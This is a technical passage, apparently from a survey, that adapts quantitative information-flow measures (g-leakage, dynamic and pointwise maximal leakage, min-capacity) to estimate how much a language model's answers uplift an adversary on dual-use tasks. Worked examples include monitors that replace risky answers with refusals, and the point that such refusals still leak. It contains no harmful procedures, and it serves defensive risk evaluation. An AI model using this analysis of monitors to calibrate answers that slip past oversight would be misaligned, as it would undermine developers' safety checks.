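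Baselines also differ by subject. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access had mean scores of 0.051 on a virology test, 0.104 on a test about human pathogens and 0.167 on a coding task. An analyst who used the coding baseline for virology would set the novices' starting score at more than three times its measured value.

Even an accurate score does not give the complete prior. The expert and the reader with two candidates would both be right half the time with their first choice, but with one guess and no penalty, the model's answer is worth 1/14 to the expert and 1/2 to the reader. To tell them apart, the organisers would have to ask participants to assign a probability to every option.

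A weaker language model can provide the baseline instead, either as a tool for the participants or, in automated tests, as a stand-in for the adversary. It is inexpensive to run, anyone can repeat the test, and it can give a probability for every option. It also lets a developer measure, before a release, what the new model adds to those that people can already use. But this baseline rises with each release. Suppose three successive models raise a novice's chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, then to 1/2 and then to 1. Each model adds one bit to its predecessor, so none of the three comparisons shows the full three-bit increase. A second comparison, against a fixed baseline such as web search without language models, would show it.

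Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, give a formula that fits comparisons with any baseline. They wanted to know how much shared data reveals about a person beyond what its intended use already discloses, so they compared an adversary who has two sources with one who has only one. Applied to a language model, their measure is

log₂ (chance of a correct guess from the baseline and the model's answer ÷ chance of a correct guess from the baseline alone)

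If a web search already identifies the half of the list that contains the working procedure, the model's answer scores zero bits. If the search reveals only whether the working procedure has an odd or even number, the adversary's chance of success is 1/4 with the search alone and 1/2 with the search and the answer together, so the answer scores one bit.

Better baseline access can make the answer more valuable. With a penalty of 1, the answer is worth nothing to a novice, but worth 1 to a novice whose search has ruled out every procedure except 1 and 5.

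When several kinds of adversary are plausible, the analyst can calculate the gain for each and report the largest. *An Operational Approach* (2018) justifies this caution by noting that a security guarantee is void if any of its assumptions about the adversary is false. In the table, the reader with two candidates has the largest gain under all three penalties. Such readers may be rare, so the analyst should also report the other results and estimate how common each type is.

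Averaging the priors of different types can understate how much an answer helps them. An even mixture of the novice's and the expert's priors gives procedure 1 a probability of 5/16 and each of the others 11/112. With a penalty of 1, someone with those beliefs gains only 1/56 from the answer. The average of the two readers' actual gains, 0 and 2/7, is 1/7, which is eight times as much. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) makes the related objection that a single prior can miss structure in what the adversary knows, such as the strategies people use to make up passwords.

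### The perfect reasoner

All of these priors describe people who don't yet know which procedure works. Their ignorance is hard to explain within the theory, because it assumes an adversary who reasons perfectly and without effort. If published data are enough to work out which of the eight procedures works, this adversary already gives that procedure a probability of 1, and no answer from a model can leak anything.

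A real novice might need months to reach the same conclusion, and a model could save them that work. An analyst who sets the novice's prior at 1/8 for this reason no longer assumes perfect reasoning before the answer, but the formulas still assume it afterwards.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) uses a safe to illustrate the problem. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it, and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. Someone offers to reveal the first 20 digits. By the usual definition, this information has no value, because it doesn't change the probability of any secret number. But it cuts the possible combinations from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of about 35,000 years.

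The assumption also causes problems outside security. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are simple to describe, so classical information theory implies that the program learned almost nothing, even though it plays at a superhuman level.

### Charging for the search

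Halpern and Pass solve this by having the decision-maker choose an algorithm, with a payoff that depends on the state of the world, the action the algorithm selects and the computational resources it uses. If the decision-maker can try at most 2²⁰ combinations, the best algorithm opens the safe with probability 1/2²⁰, for an expected payoff of about 95 cents. Given the first 20 digits, the decision-maker is certain to open it, so the information is worth almost the full $1,000,000.

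They similarly define the value of a conversation as the expected payoff of the best algorithm that can exchange messages with an informant, minus that of the best algorithm whose partner stays silent. If the informant is a language model, this value is close to uplift, the advantage the model gives over baseline access. A follow-up, *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), points out that the same framework covers the benefit of learning a better algorithm, which is often what a user wants from a model.

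The framework also accounts for readers who can't use an answer. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an informant will reveal a number between 1 and 100 only to someone who can factor the product of two large primes. If the prize for guessing the number is 100, the conversation is worth 99 to a perfect reasoner and about nothing to anyone for whom the effort of factoring outweighs the prize.

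For the eight procedures, suppose the novice could find the right half of the list without the model, by a search that costs k. A success gains 1 and a failure costs nothing. Without the model, the novice either guesses at once, for an expected gain of 1/8, or searches first, for 1/4 − k. With the model's answer, the expected gain is 1/4. The value of the answer is therefore

1/4 − (the larger of 1/8 and 1/4 − k) = the smaller of 1/8 and k

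If searching takes no effort, the answer is worth nothing to the novice, as the standard theory implies for public facts. If searching takes some effort, the answer is worth exactly the effort it saves. If searching takes so much effort that the novice would not have tried, the answer is worth as much as it would be if the fact were secret.

Of the repairs, this one most faithfully represents a model that saves labour, but the analyst has to express months of work in the same units as success. The right conversion rate differs between a patient adversary with free evenings and one with a deadline. The adversary's expectations also matter, because someone who wrongly believes that a search would take a year will not start it.

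### Using measured performance instead of a prior

A simpler fix avoids modelling the adversary's reasoning. The analyst measures how often people succeed in a fixed time with baseline access, and how often similar people succeed when they also have the model. The first success rate replaces prior g-vulnerability, and the second replaces posterior g-vulnerability. Anything participants fail to find or work out lowers the success rate, as it should. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for instance, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment.

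In exchange, the analyst gives up most of what the theory can calculate. With a prior and a channel, the analyst can calculate the effect of a different gain function or a different answer, whereas each new pair of success rates requires a new trial. The difference between the two rates can also be negative, because a model may mislead people or waste their time. The result also depends on the time limit, since a group that scores 5% in an afternoon might score much higher in eight weeks.

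The "before" and "after" figures must both come from real people or both from a perfect reasoner. Suppose novices with web search succeed 1/8 of the time, but the published data are enough to work out the answer. A perfect reasoner with the same access would always succeed, even if the model's reply were blank. Using novices for the "before" figure and the perfect reasoner for the "after" figure would therefore credit a blank reply with raising the chance of success from 1/8 to 1.

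### Limiting the adversary to feasible inferences

The remaining repair keeps the calculation but restricts what the adversary can infer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Here F denotes the family, X the secret and Y the model's output. Each rule f takes either an output y or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible secret. The observer uses the best rule in the family, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true secret:

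H_F(X) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[∅](x) for any rule f in F

H_F(X|Y) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[y](x) for any rule f in F

The usable information in the output is H_F(X) − H_F(X|Y). If F contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues add one condition, that the observer can always ignore the output. For any set of probabilities that some rule in F can return, F must also contain a rule that returns those probabilities whatever the input.

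Suppose the model's reply about the eight procedures consists of two symbols, each A or B. If the symbols match, the working procedure is one of 1 to 4, and if they differ, it is one of 5 to 8. In both cases, either symbol on its own is equally likely to be A or B. A reader who can use only one symbol therefore still has the three bits of uncertainty they started with, and the reply gives them no usable information. If a simple program compares the symbols and prints "same" or "different", its output gives this reader one bit of usable information and reduces their uncertainty to two bits. Shannon's perfect reasoner could already get that bit from the original reply.

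Even with the restriction, usable information is never negative on average, and it is zero when the output is independent of the secret. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single instance can be negative. If the family is not too complex, an analyst can also estimate usable information from samples with a known margin of error.

If we limit what the adversary can compute, the main loss is the rule that processing an output cannot increase the leak. McIver and colleagues (2014) prove this rule for g-leakage under any prior and gain function in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*. They argue that an adversary who has the original output can do the processing themselves, but a limited adversary may be unable to do so. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, where a reader may predict almost nothing from an encrypted message but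 a great deal from the plain text.

This means developers can't assume that a safety finding about one answer holds for everything someone might make from it. Under the standard theory, an answer that leaks little still leaks little after anyone summarises, translates or analyses it. The restricted theory doesn't guarantee this, because a novice who can't use a technical answer might be able to use a second model's explanation of it. McIver and colleagues expect a weaker rule to hold, in which processing an answer adds no leakage if the adversary could have done the processing efficiently. The family F should therefore include whatever the adversary can do with other tools, such as other language models.

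Researchers disagree about how to describe the increase. Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing creates none and only makes existing information more usable. This is mostly a difference in wording when measuring harm, because the adversary's chance of success rises by the same amount under either description. *Data Checklist* also describes a conditional version of usable information, which excludes what the observer can get from other specified inputs. An analyst could use it to subtract what web search contributes.

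Usable information still scores beliefs with a logarithm, as Shannon's measure does, so it has the weakness that led Smith to replace that measure. The same restriction works with a gain function, however. Let a strategy s be a rule that chooses an action for each output, and let the adversary use only strategies from a feasible set S:

V_g,S(π,C) = the maximum over s in S of [the sum over x and y of π(x)C(x,y)g(s(y),x)]

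If S includes every strategy, this is ordinary posterior g-vulnerability. The leak is never negative if the adversary can always ignore the output and take the best action they could have found without it.

Deciding which strategies belong in S is harder. Cryptographers usually admit any strategy whose running time grows slowly enough as the secret gets longer, and McIver and colleagues suggest the same for leakage. That works for keys, which can have any length, but not for a list of eight procedures, whose size is fixed. A limit on running time also doesn't describe what a tired novice will notice in a page of text. In practice, the analyst has to choose actual readers, whether people or language models, and judge from their performance which inferences are feasible.

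## Scoring one answer or the whole model, by ratio or by difference

Once the goal and the adversary are described, the analyst compares the adversary's expected gain with and without the model's output. The comparison can be a ratio or a difference, and the gain with the output can cover every answer the model might give or only the one it gave. Each of these choices can change which answer or adversary looks most worrying.

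### Ratio or difference

The answer that names the right half of the eight procedures affects four adversaries as follows. Each gets one guess, and failure costs nothing.

| Adversary | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Novice who can complete the right procedure only one time in ten | 1/80 | 1/40 | 2 | 1/80 |
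| Expert | 1/2 | 4/7 | 8/7 | 1/14 |
| Reader with two candidates | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Three of the four have the same ratio, but the difference is 40 times as large for the reader with two candidates as for the unskilled novice.

Alvim and colleagues argue for using the difference with a more extreme case. An output that raises the chance of a correct guess from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ multiplies that chance by 2³⁰⁰, a leakage of 300 bits. But the increase is smaller than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the adversary still has no realistic chance of guessing correctly.

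The difference can also be misleading. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise in the chance of success from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are rises of 0.3. They suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. One reason to agree is that almost every success in the first case depends on the output, whereas four in seven successes in the second would have happened without it. But the expected damage rises equally in both cases, because a hundred such adversaries would have about 30 more successes either way.

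For a fixed adversary and goal, the ratio and the difference rank systems in the same order, provided the gain without the output is above zero. An analyst who only wants to know which of two models helps the novice more can therefore use either. The choice matters when comparing scores across adversaries or goals, or against a limit.

The ratio and the difference also require different information about the gains. A common factor cancels out of the ratio, so the analyst doesn't need to know how severe a success would be, or how often the novice would carry out the right procedure, as long as the answer doesn't change either. Adding the same amount to every gain leaves the difference unchanged but alters the ratio. For example, adding 1 to every gain means that the answer raises the expected gain from 9/8 to 5/4. The difference is still 1/8, but the ratio falls from 2 to 10/9.

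A ratio also requires a positive starting value. With a failure penalty of 1/5, the novice abstains before seeing the answer, for a gain of 0, and has an expected gain of 1/10 afterwards. The difference is 1/10, but the ratio is undefined. Negative values are worse because they produce a ratio that looks meaningful but can mislead. If the penalty is 1 and the novice must make an attempt, the expected gain rises from −3/4 to −1/2, but the ratio is 2/3, which suggests a decline.

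The safest practice is to report the gains before and after, so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference. For a decision about harm, the difference is the better summary, because multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the expected extra damage. A small difference can therefore matter when each success does great damage. For example, if a success would kill a million people, raising its probability from one in a million to eleven in a million adds ten expected deaths per attempt. The ratio is useful when the size of the gains is unknown, or when the analyst wants to know how much of the adversary's success depends on the model.

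Alvim and colleagues point out that the difference also affects whether an adversary will try to obtain an answer. If the gains are in money, an adversary has no financial reason to seek an answer that costs more than the difference to obtain.

### All possible answers or one answer

Static leakage covers every output a system might produce, and dynamic leakage covers the one it did produce. Static leakage can be an average or a worst case. If p_y is the adversary's posterior after output y, the additive versions are:

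expected leakage = [the average over y of V_g(p_y)] − V_g(π)

worst-case leakage = [the maximum over y of V_g(p_y)] − V_g(π)

dynamic leakage of y = V_g(p_y) − V_g(π)

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a static measure, because the answers don't exist yet. A monitor that checks each answer to determine whether to stop the conversation requires a dynamic measure.

The average can hide a dangerous answer. Chu, Hashimoto and Seki (2019), in *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage*, point out that a program may pass as secure because its average leakage is small, even though some runs reveal the whole secret. Suppose a model names the working procedure once in a thousand runs and otherwise gives nothing useful. The novice's average chance of success rises from 0.125 to 0.125875, an expected leakage of less than 0.001. The worst-case leakage is 0.875, the largest possible. The average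 is the right figure for the expected damage from questioning the model once, but it is a poor guide to how much the rare answer helps someone who receives it.

Scoring one answer also avoids filling in the whole channel, because an evaluator can ask readers for their beliefs before and after they see an actual answer. But subtracting one vulnerability from the other, as in the formula above, can then give the wrong sign.

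### When learning something looks like a loss

Bielova's *Dynamic Leakage* illustrates the problem with a secret that has three possible values. We can think of them as three procedures, which the adversary gives probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of working. The program prints "a" if the first procedure works and "b" otherwise. After seeing "b", the adversary knows that the first procedure fails and gives each of the others a probability of 1/2.

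The adversary has learned that their favourite procedure is useless, yet their Shannon uncertainty has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the dynamic leakage is −0.33 bits. Smith's measure has the same defect. The chance of a correct guess appears to fall from 7/8 to 1/2, which gives a min-entropy leakage of −0.81 bits. Over both outputs, the averages are positive, at 0.54 bits for Shannon's measure and 0.1 bits for Smith's.

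A monitor using these scores would treat "b" as an answer that made the adversary less dangerous. But 7/8 was the adversary's chance of success before the output was known. On runs that print "b", an adversary who kept to the original plan would always fail.

Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, fix the definition by separating two uses of the adversary's beliefs. One set of probabilities, the belief, determines which action the adversary takes, and a second, the baseline, determines that action's expected gain. The baseline should be the best available description of the truth, and when the analyst scores a single output, it is normally the adversary's posterior.

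Write V_g(p‖q) for the expected gain, under baseline p, of the action that looks best under belief q. The repaired leakage of output y is

V_g(p_y‖p_y) − V_g(p_y‖π)

The first term is what the adversary can expect after using the output to choose an action. The second is what they could have expected on the same run if they had kept their original choice. In Bielova's example, the original guess cannot succeed after "b" and the new guess succeeds with probability 1/2, so the leakage is +1/2. With Shannon's measure, the expected loss against the posterior is 4 bits for the original forecast and 1 bit for the new one, so the leakage is +3 bits.

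The expert's two possible answers in the eight-procedure example show how the old and new definitions are related. The expert initially assigns procedure 1 a probability of 1/2 and gets one guess without a penalty.

| Answer | Probability | Old dynamic leakage | Repaired dynamic leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 to 4" | 5/7 | 7/10 − 1/2 = 1/5 | 7/10 − 7/10 = 0 |
| "5 to 8" | 2/7 | 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 | 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 |
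| Average | | 1/14 | 1/14 |

The old definition counts "1 to 4" as helping the expert and "5 to 8" as hurting. The new definition correctly reverses this, because only "5 to 8" changes what the expert does. Both definitions give the same average over answers, so the error doesn't affect static leakage. The corrected measure is the same as the value Frankel and Kamenica assign to a single piece of news, but here it was derived through security research.

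The definition needs a rule for ties. The novice has eight equally good first guesses, and Soares and colleagues assume that an adversary in this position picks one at random. The novice's chance of guessing correctly is then 1/8 before the answer and 1/4 after it, so the leakage is 1/8. If we assumed instead that the novice's first guess was one of the four procedures that remain after the answer, the leakage would be zero.

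The analyst also has to know which set of beliefs is better informed, because the formula gives a result of zero or more whichever set is used as the baseline. The order is obvious when the two sets are one reader's beliefs before and after an answer. Two people who have read different answers may have no such order, and then the measure can't compare them.

### Answers that mislead

The distinction between belief and reality goes back to *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider. They argued that uncertainty and accuracy are separate properties, because an attacker can be certain and wrong. They therefore measure information flow against the true secret, as the fall in −log₂ of the probability that the attacker assigns to it.

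In one of their examples, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C a probability of 1% each. The password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now considers B and C equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, but the probability they assign to C also rises, from 0.01 to 0.5, so the information flow is 5.64 bits.

*Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) objects that this is more than the 1.58 bits needed to store one of three passwords, and asks where the extra information could come from. Clarkson and colleagues had already explained that the attacker's belief was so wrong that correcting it took a large amount of information. The number is large because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes without limit. For an adversary who gets one guess, the same experiment raises the chance of success from 0 to 1/2, and no experiment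 could raise it by more than 1.

When the truth is the baseline, an output can also have a valid negative score. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that prints a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and reverses it otherwise. An attacker who starts undecided and sees a reversed bit becomes 99% sure of the wrong value. Their uncertainty falls by 0.92 bits, which an uncertainty measure would count as a leak, but their accuracy falls by 5.64 bits.

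Language models often give wrong answers, particularly after an attack has broken their safeguards, as Nikolić and colleagues found. Suppose procedure 1 works, but the model tells the expert that the working procedure is among 5 to 8, and the expert believes it and switches. The answer's leakage is 1/4 when judged by the expert's posterior, as in the table above, but −1 when judged by the truth, because the answer turned a certain success into a certain failure. A wrong answer does the most damage when the adversary would otherwise have chosen correctly. The same answer lowers a novice's chance of success by only 1/8, because the novice had only a 1/8 chance of picking procedure 1.

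Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The adversary can't calculate the second because they don't know the correct answer. A monitor without an answer key can't either, but an evaluator who wrote the test questions usually can. Automated tests use a score called impermissible information leakage to measure how much a stand-in adversary's belief in a harmful correct answer rises, so it also uses the correct answer as its reference point.

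Errors don't remove the average leak if the adversary knows how common they are. If the model names the right half of the list 90% of the time, a novice who follows it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225, compared with 0.125 without the model. If it is right only 40% of the time, a novice who knows this can choose from the other half and succeed with probability 0.15, but one who trusts the model succeeds with probability 0.1, which is worse than having no model. The rule that average leakage is never negative assumes that the adversary knows the channel, and few users know how reliable a model is on an unfamiliar subject.

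### Which guarantees survive for a single output

Soares and colleagues checked which properties of static leakage carry over to one run. The results depend on the baseline:

| Property | Average over outputs | One output, judged by the better-informed reader's posterior | One output, judged by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| An output unrelated to the secret leaks nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds |
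| Leakage is never negative | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Processing an output cannot make it more useful | Holds | Holds for one step | Can fail |

The last failure is the least intuitive. In the paper's example, the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and the true answer is "no". One program reports the true answer with probability 2/3, but on this run it prints "yes". A second program takes that output, leaving "no" unchanged and changing "yes" to "no" half of the time, and on this run it prints "no". Someone who sees only the second output therefore guesses correctly, while seeing only the first would lead them to guess "yes".

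The second program makes the system safer on average, lowering the chance of a correct guess from 2/3 to 7/12, but on this run it undid an earlier error. A developer who adds a step that edits or blurs a model's answers can therefore claim that the answers leak less on average to a perfect reasoner, but some individual answers may become more useful.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

All of these dynamic scores require a gain function. If the analyst knows what the adversary believes but not what they want, pointwise maximal leakage gives a ceiling for one output under every goal with non-negative gains. Saeidian and colleagues define it as

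log [the maximum over x of p(x|y)/p(x)]

where p(x) is the prior probability of secret x and p(x|y) is its probability after output y. In words, one finds the secret whose probability the output multiplied by the largest factor, and takes the logarithm of that factor. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

This is a ceiling for every goal whose gains are non-negative. If M is the largest factor, no posterior probability p(x|y) is more than M times its prior. The expected gain from any action w after the output is the sum over x of p(x|y)g(w,x), so it is at most M times the expected gain from w beforehand. That is at most M times the expected gain from the best action beforehand. The output therefore can't multiply the adversary's expected gain by more than M.

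Some adversary reaches the ceiling. Let x* be the secret whose probability rose by the factor M, and suppose an adversary can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the secret is x* and a safe alternative that always pays p(x*). Before the output, both options have an expected value of p(x*). Afterwards, the bet is worth p(x*|y), which is M times as much. Saeidian and colleagues obtain the same formula by starting from an adversary who wants to guess some unknown property of the secret.

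Pointwise maximal leakage is never negative, because the prior and posterior probabilities each add up to 1, so the posteriors can't all be lower than the priors. For output "b" in Bielova's example, the factor is (1/2)/(1/16) = 8, or 3 bits. Unexpected answers tend to score higher. For the expert, "1 to 4" scores 0.49 bits and "5 to 8" scores 1.81 bits.

It is still a ratio, so an answer that raises a procedure's probability from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 10 bits, even though the procedure remains very unlikely to work. It also excludes failure penalties, which make some gains negative. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterpart for cautious adversaries who want to minimise a loss. This counterpart uses the largest value of p(x)/p(x|y), which is infinite whenever an output rules out a previously possible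 secret. Each of the two answers about the eight procedures rules out four of them, so this measure would be infinite for both and could not distinguish them from an answer that names the working procedure.

The main use of a score for each output is to separate systems that have the same average. Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems with three equally likely secrets:

| Secret | System A: y₁ | A: y₂ | A: y₃ | System B: y₁ | B: y₂ | B: y₃ |
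|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Both systems raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, so each has an average leakage of one bit. The individual outputs are less alike:

| Output | Probability | Chance that the best guess is right | Pointwise maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
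| A: y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| A: y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 bits |
| A: y₃ | 1/6 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| B: any output | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 1 bit |

System A reveals the secret completely in one run out of six, while system B always leaves some doubt. If the adversary loses 99 times as much from a failure as it gains from a success, system A is worth 1/6 to the adversary and system B is worth nothing.

A developer could use these scores to set a limit that every output must meet, or one that most outputs must meet. Saeidian and colleagues show that only a limit on every output is guaranteed to hold after the outputs are processed further. In their example, five-sixths of a system's outputs multiply the probability of any secret by at most 1.2, and the rest reveal the secret completely. If someone merges each revealing output with a common one, so that readers can't tell the two apart, no output reveals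 the secret completely any more. But every output can now multiply the probability of a secret by 1.33, so none of them meets the 1.2 limit.

Blocking the worst outputs has a similar complication, because a refusal is also an output. Suppose a monitor replaces y₃ in system A with a refusal and leaves the other outputs unchanged. An adversary who knows this rule learns from the refusal that the secret is x₃, just as they would from y₃. If the monitor also replaces y₂ with a refusal, then after a refusal the secret is x₂ with probability 1/3 and x₃ with probability 2/3, so the refusal leaks 1 bit instead of 1.58.

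## Bounding the leak when the goal or the adversary is unknown

Pointwise maximal leakage covers every goal with non-negative gains, but the analyst must still know the adversary's prior. Before a release, a developer rarely knows who will question the model or what they will want. The goals can also change later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which seems harmless to reveal today but may not be once medical researchers find new links between diet and disease. Lecture slides from a 2014 course in Pisa, *Quantitative approaches to information protection*, add that dismissing a threat as unlikely in practice is risky, because adversaries try to guess and exploit the defender's assumptions.

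When the prior, the gain function or both are unknown, an evaluator can instead calculate a capacity, which is the largest leak the channel can cause under those conditions.

### Min-capacity and the Miracle theorem

Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage that a channel C can cause under any prior. To calculate it, take the largest entry in each column of the channel, add these up and take the logarithm:

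M = the sum over y of [the maximum over x of C(x,y)]

min-capacity = log₂ M

A uniform prior always attains this maximum. With n equally likely secrets, the chance of a correct guess is 1/n before the output and M/n after it. In the first example channel, which has three procedures, the largest entries for the four outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so M is 2, which matches the doubling we calculated there.

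M is defined using only an adversary who makes one exact guess, but it also limits other adversaries. In 2012 Smith and his co-authors proved that, for any prior and any gain function without negative values, seeing the output multiplies the adversary's expected gain by at most M. This result is known as the Miracle theorem.

The proof takes a few lines. The expected gain after the output is

V_g(π,C) = the sum over y of [the maximum over w of the sum over x of π(x)C(x,y)g(w,x)]

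In each column, replace every entry C(x,y) with the largest entry in that column. Since π(x)g(w,x) is never negative, the replacement can't lower the total. The largest entry is now a common factor that we can take outside the inner sum, which leaves the expected gain from w before any output. The maximum of that over w is V_g(π). Each column therefore contributes at most its largest entry times V_g(π), and adding up the columns gives

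V_g(π,C) ≤ M × V_g(π)

The answer that names the right half of the eight procedures has two possible values. Each is certain for four of the procedures and impossible for the other four, so M is 1 + 1 = 2 and the min-capacity is one bit. No adversary with non-negative gains can more than double their expected gain:

| Adversary | Expected gain before | Twice that | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
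| Novice | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Expert | 1/2 | 1 | 4/7 |
| Reader with two candidates | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert who loses 1 by failing | 0 | 0 | 2/7 |

The novice and the reader with two candidates reach the limit, but the expert with the failure penalty exceeds it because the expert's gain function takes negative values. Before the answer, this expert risks a loss if any of procedures 2 to 8 is the one that works. The answer "1 to 4" removes the risk from procedures 5 to 8, whose entries in that answer's column are 0. The proof would replace those zeros with ones, which restores the losses and makes the total smaller instead of larger.

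We can still get a limit for this expert by adding a constant to every gain. If the largest possible loss is c, adding c removes the negative values. Applying the theorem to the new gains and rearranging gives

V_g(π,C) − V_g(π) ≤ (M − 1)(V_g(π) + c)

With M = 2 and c = 1, the expert's expected gain can rise by at most 1. This bound is uninformative because learning the secret outright would also be worth 1. The formula is more useful when M is close to 1. If the model names the right half only 60% of the time, M is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the expert's expected gain can rise by at most 0.2.

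Knowing the adversary's prior doesn't lower the limit on the ratio unless the prior rules out some secrets. For any prior that doesn't, Alvim and colleagues construct a gain function that reaches M, in which the gain from a correct guess is inversely proportional to the secret's prior probability. For example, the earlier cancer test has zero min-entropy leakage when one person in 125 has cancer, but it multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, the value of M, for someone who values a correct "cancer" 124 times as much as a correct "no cancer".

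### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) derived the same formula in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Their adversary wants to guess a quantity that depends on the secret, possibly with some randomness, and the defender doesn't know which quantity. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing any such quantity correctly. Maximal leakage equals min-capacity whenever every secret has a positive prior probability.

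Their proof splits likely secrets into smaller pieces. For our expert, who thinks procedure 1 is seven times as likely to work as any other, imagine that procedure 1 comes in seven equally likely variants and the expert must name the right one. There are now 14 equally likely possibilities, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/14. The answer "1 to 4" leaves ten of them and "5 to 8" leaves four, so the chance after the answer is

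5/7 × 1/10 + 2/7 × 1/4 = 1/7

The answer now doubles the expert's chance, although it raised the chance of naming the procedure only from 1/2 to 4/7. An evaluator who tests only whether the expert can name the procedure would miss the doubling.

Issa and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if the adversary chooses what to guess after seeing the output, needs only an approximate answer, gets several guesses or has some other non-negative gain function. They also show that an output with M possible values can't raise the chance of a correct guess by more than 1 − 1/M. For a one-bit answer this limit is 1/2, which is how much the reader with two candidates gains.

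Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, study an adversary who assigns a probability to each possible guess and whose gain depends only on the probability t given to the right one. Unlike an ordinary gain function g(w,x), this gain can't treat one wrong guess as closer than another. They call the resulting measure maximal g-leakage and prove that it never exceeds maximal leakage when the gain is non-negative. The two are equal if the gain is zero at t = 0, has a finite positive slope there and has diminishing returns, as with 1 − (1 − t)². Diminishing returns of this kind therefore do not reduce the worst case.

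Shannon's channel capacity can understate the leak, so it is not a safe substitute for these limits. For the answer that is right 60% of the time, Shannon's capacity is 0.03 bits, while the min-capacity is 0.26 bits, about nine times as much. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of Shannon's measure is always large enough to bound the leak.

### What each bound costs to calculate

Alvim and colleagues set out six versions of the problem, depending on what is unknown and whether the leak is measured as a ratio or a difference. When it is a difference, doubling every gain doubles the leak, so they require that the gain from any one action vary by no more than 1 across the possible secrets.

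| Unknown | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Min-capacity for one exact guess; no efficient method known for other goals | NP-complete, even for one exact guess |
| Gain function | Min-capacity, if the prior rules out no secret | Time proportional to the number of entries in the channel |
| Both | Min-capacity | An optimisation problem with no known efficient method |

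The table shows what was known in 2014. *On the Additive Capacity Problem for Quantitative Information Flow* (Chatzikokolakis, 2018) revisits the right-hand column.

A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are easy to check and an efficient way to find them would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution. The hard part here is finding the worst prior. For an adversary with one exact guess, that prior is always uniform over some of the secrets and zero for the rest, but finding the right subset may require trying nearly every subset. Eight secrets have 255 non-empty subsets, and 40 have more than a trillion. The full set is often the wrong choice. In one of the 2014 examples, with three secrets, a uniform prior gives a rise of 1/3, but the rise is 2/5 for an adversary who has ruled out the third secret.

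An analyst who knows the prior but not the goal can easily find the largest difference. For each output, the analyst calculates how much probability has to move to turn the prior into the posterior, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, and then averages over the outputs. For the novice, either answer moves a probability of 1/2 out of the half of the list that it rules out, so the difference is at most 1/2 for any goal. It is exactly 1/2 for someone who only wants to know which half contains the working procedure.

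For the expert, "1 to 4" moves a probability of 2/7 and "5 to 8" moves 5/7. The average is

5/7 × 2/7 + 2/7 × 5/7 = 20/49, or about 0.41

This limit also works with failure penalties, because adding a constant to every gain leaves the difference unchanged. When success gains 1 and failure loses 1, the gains vary by 2 instead of 1, so the limit doubles to about 0.82. The expert's actual gain of 0.29 is well below that. This limit is therefore better than min-capacity for an adversary who loses something by failing, provided that the analyst can estimate the prior.

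All of these capacities average over the outputs. Zarrabian and Sadeghi also give the limit for the worst single output when both the prior and the non-negative gain function are unknown. This limit is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two entries in the same column. The same quantity defines local differential privacy, a standard for adding randomness to people's data before anyone collects it. For the answer that is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, compared with 1.2 when averaging over the outputs. For the answer that is always right, the ratio is infinite because each output rules out some procedures.

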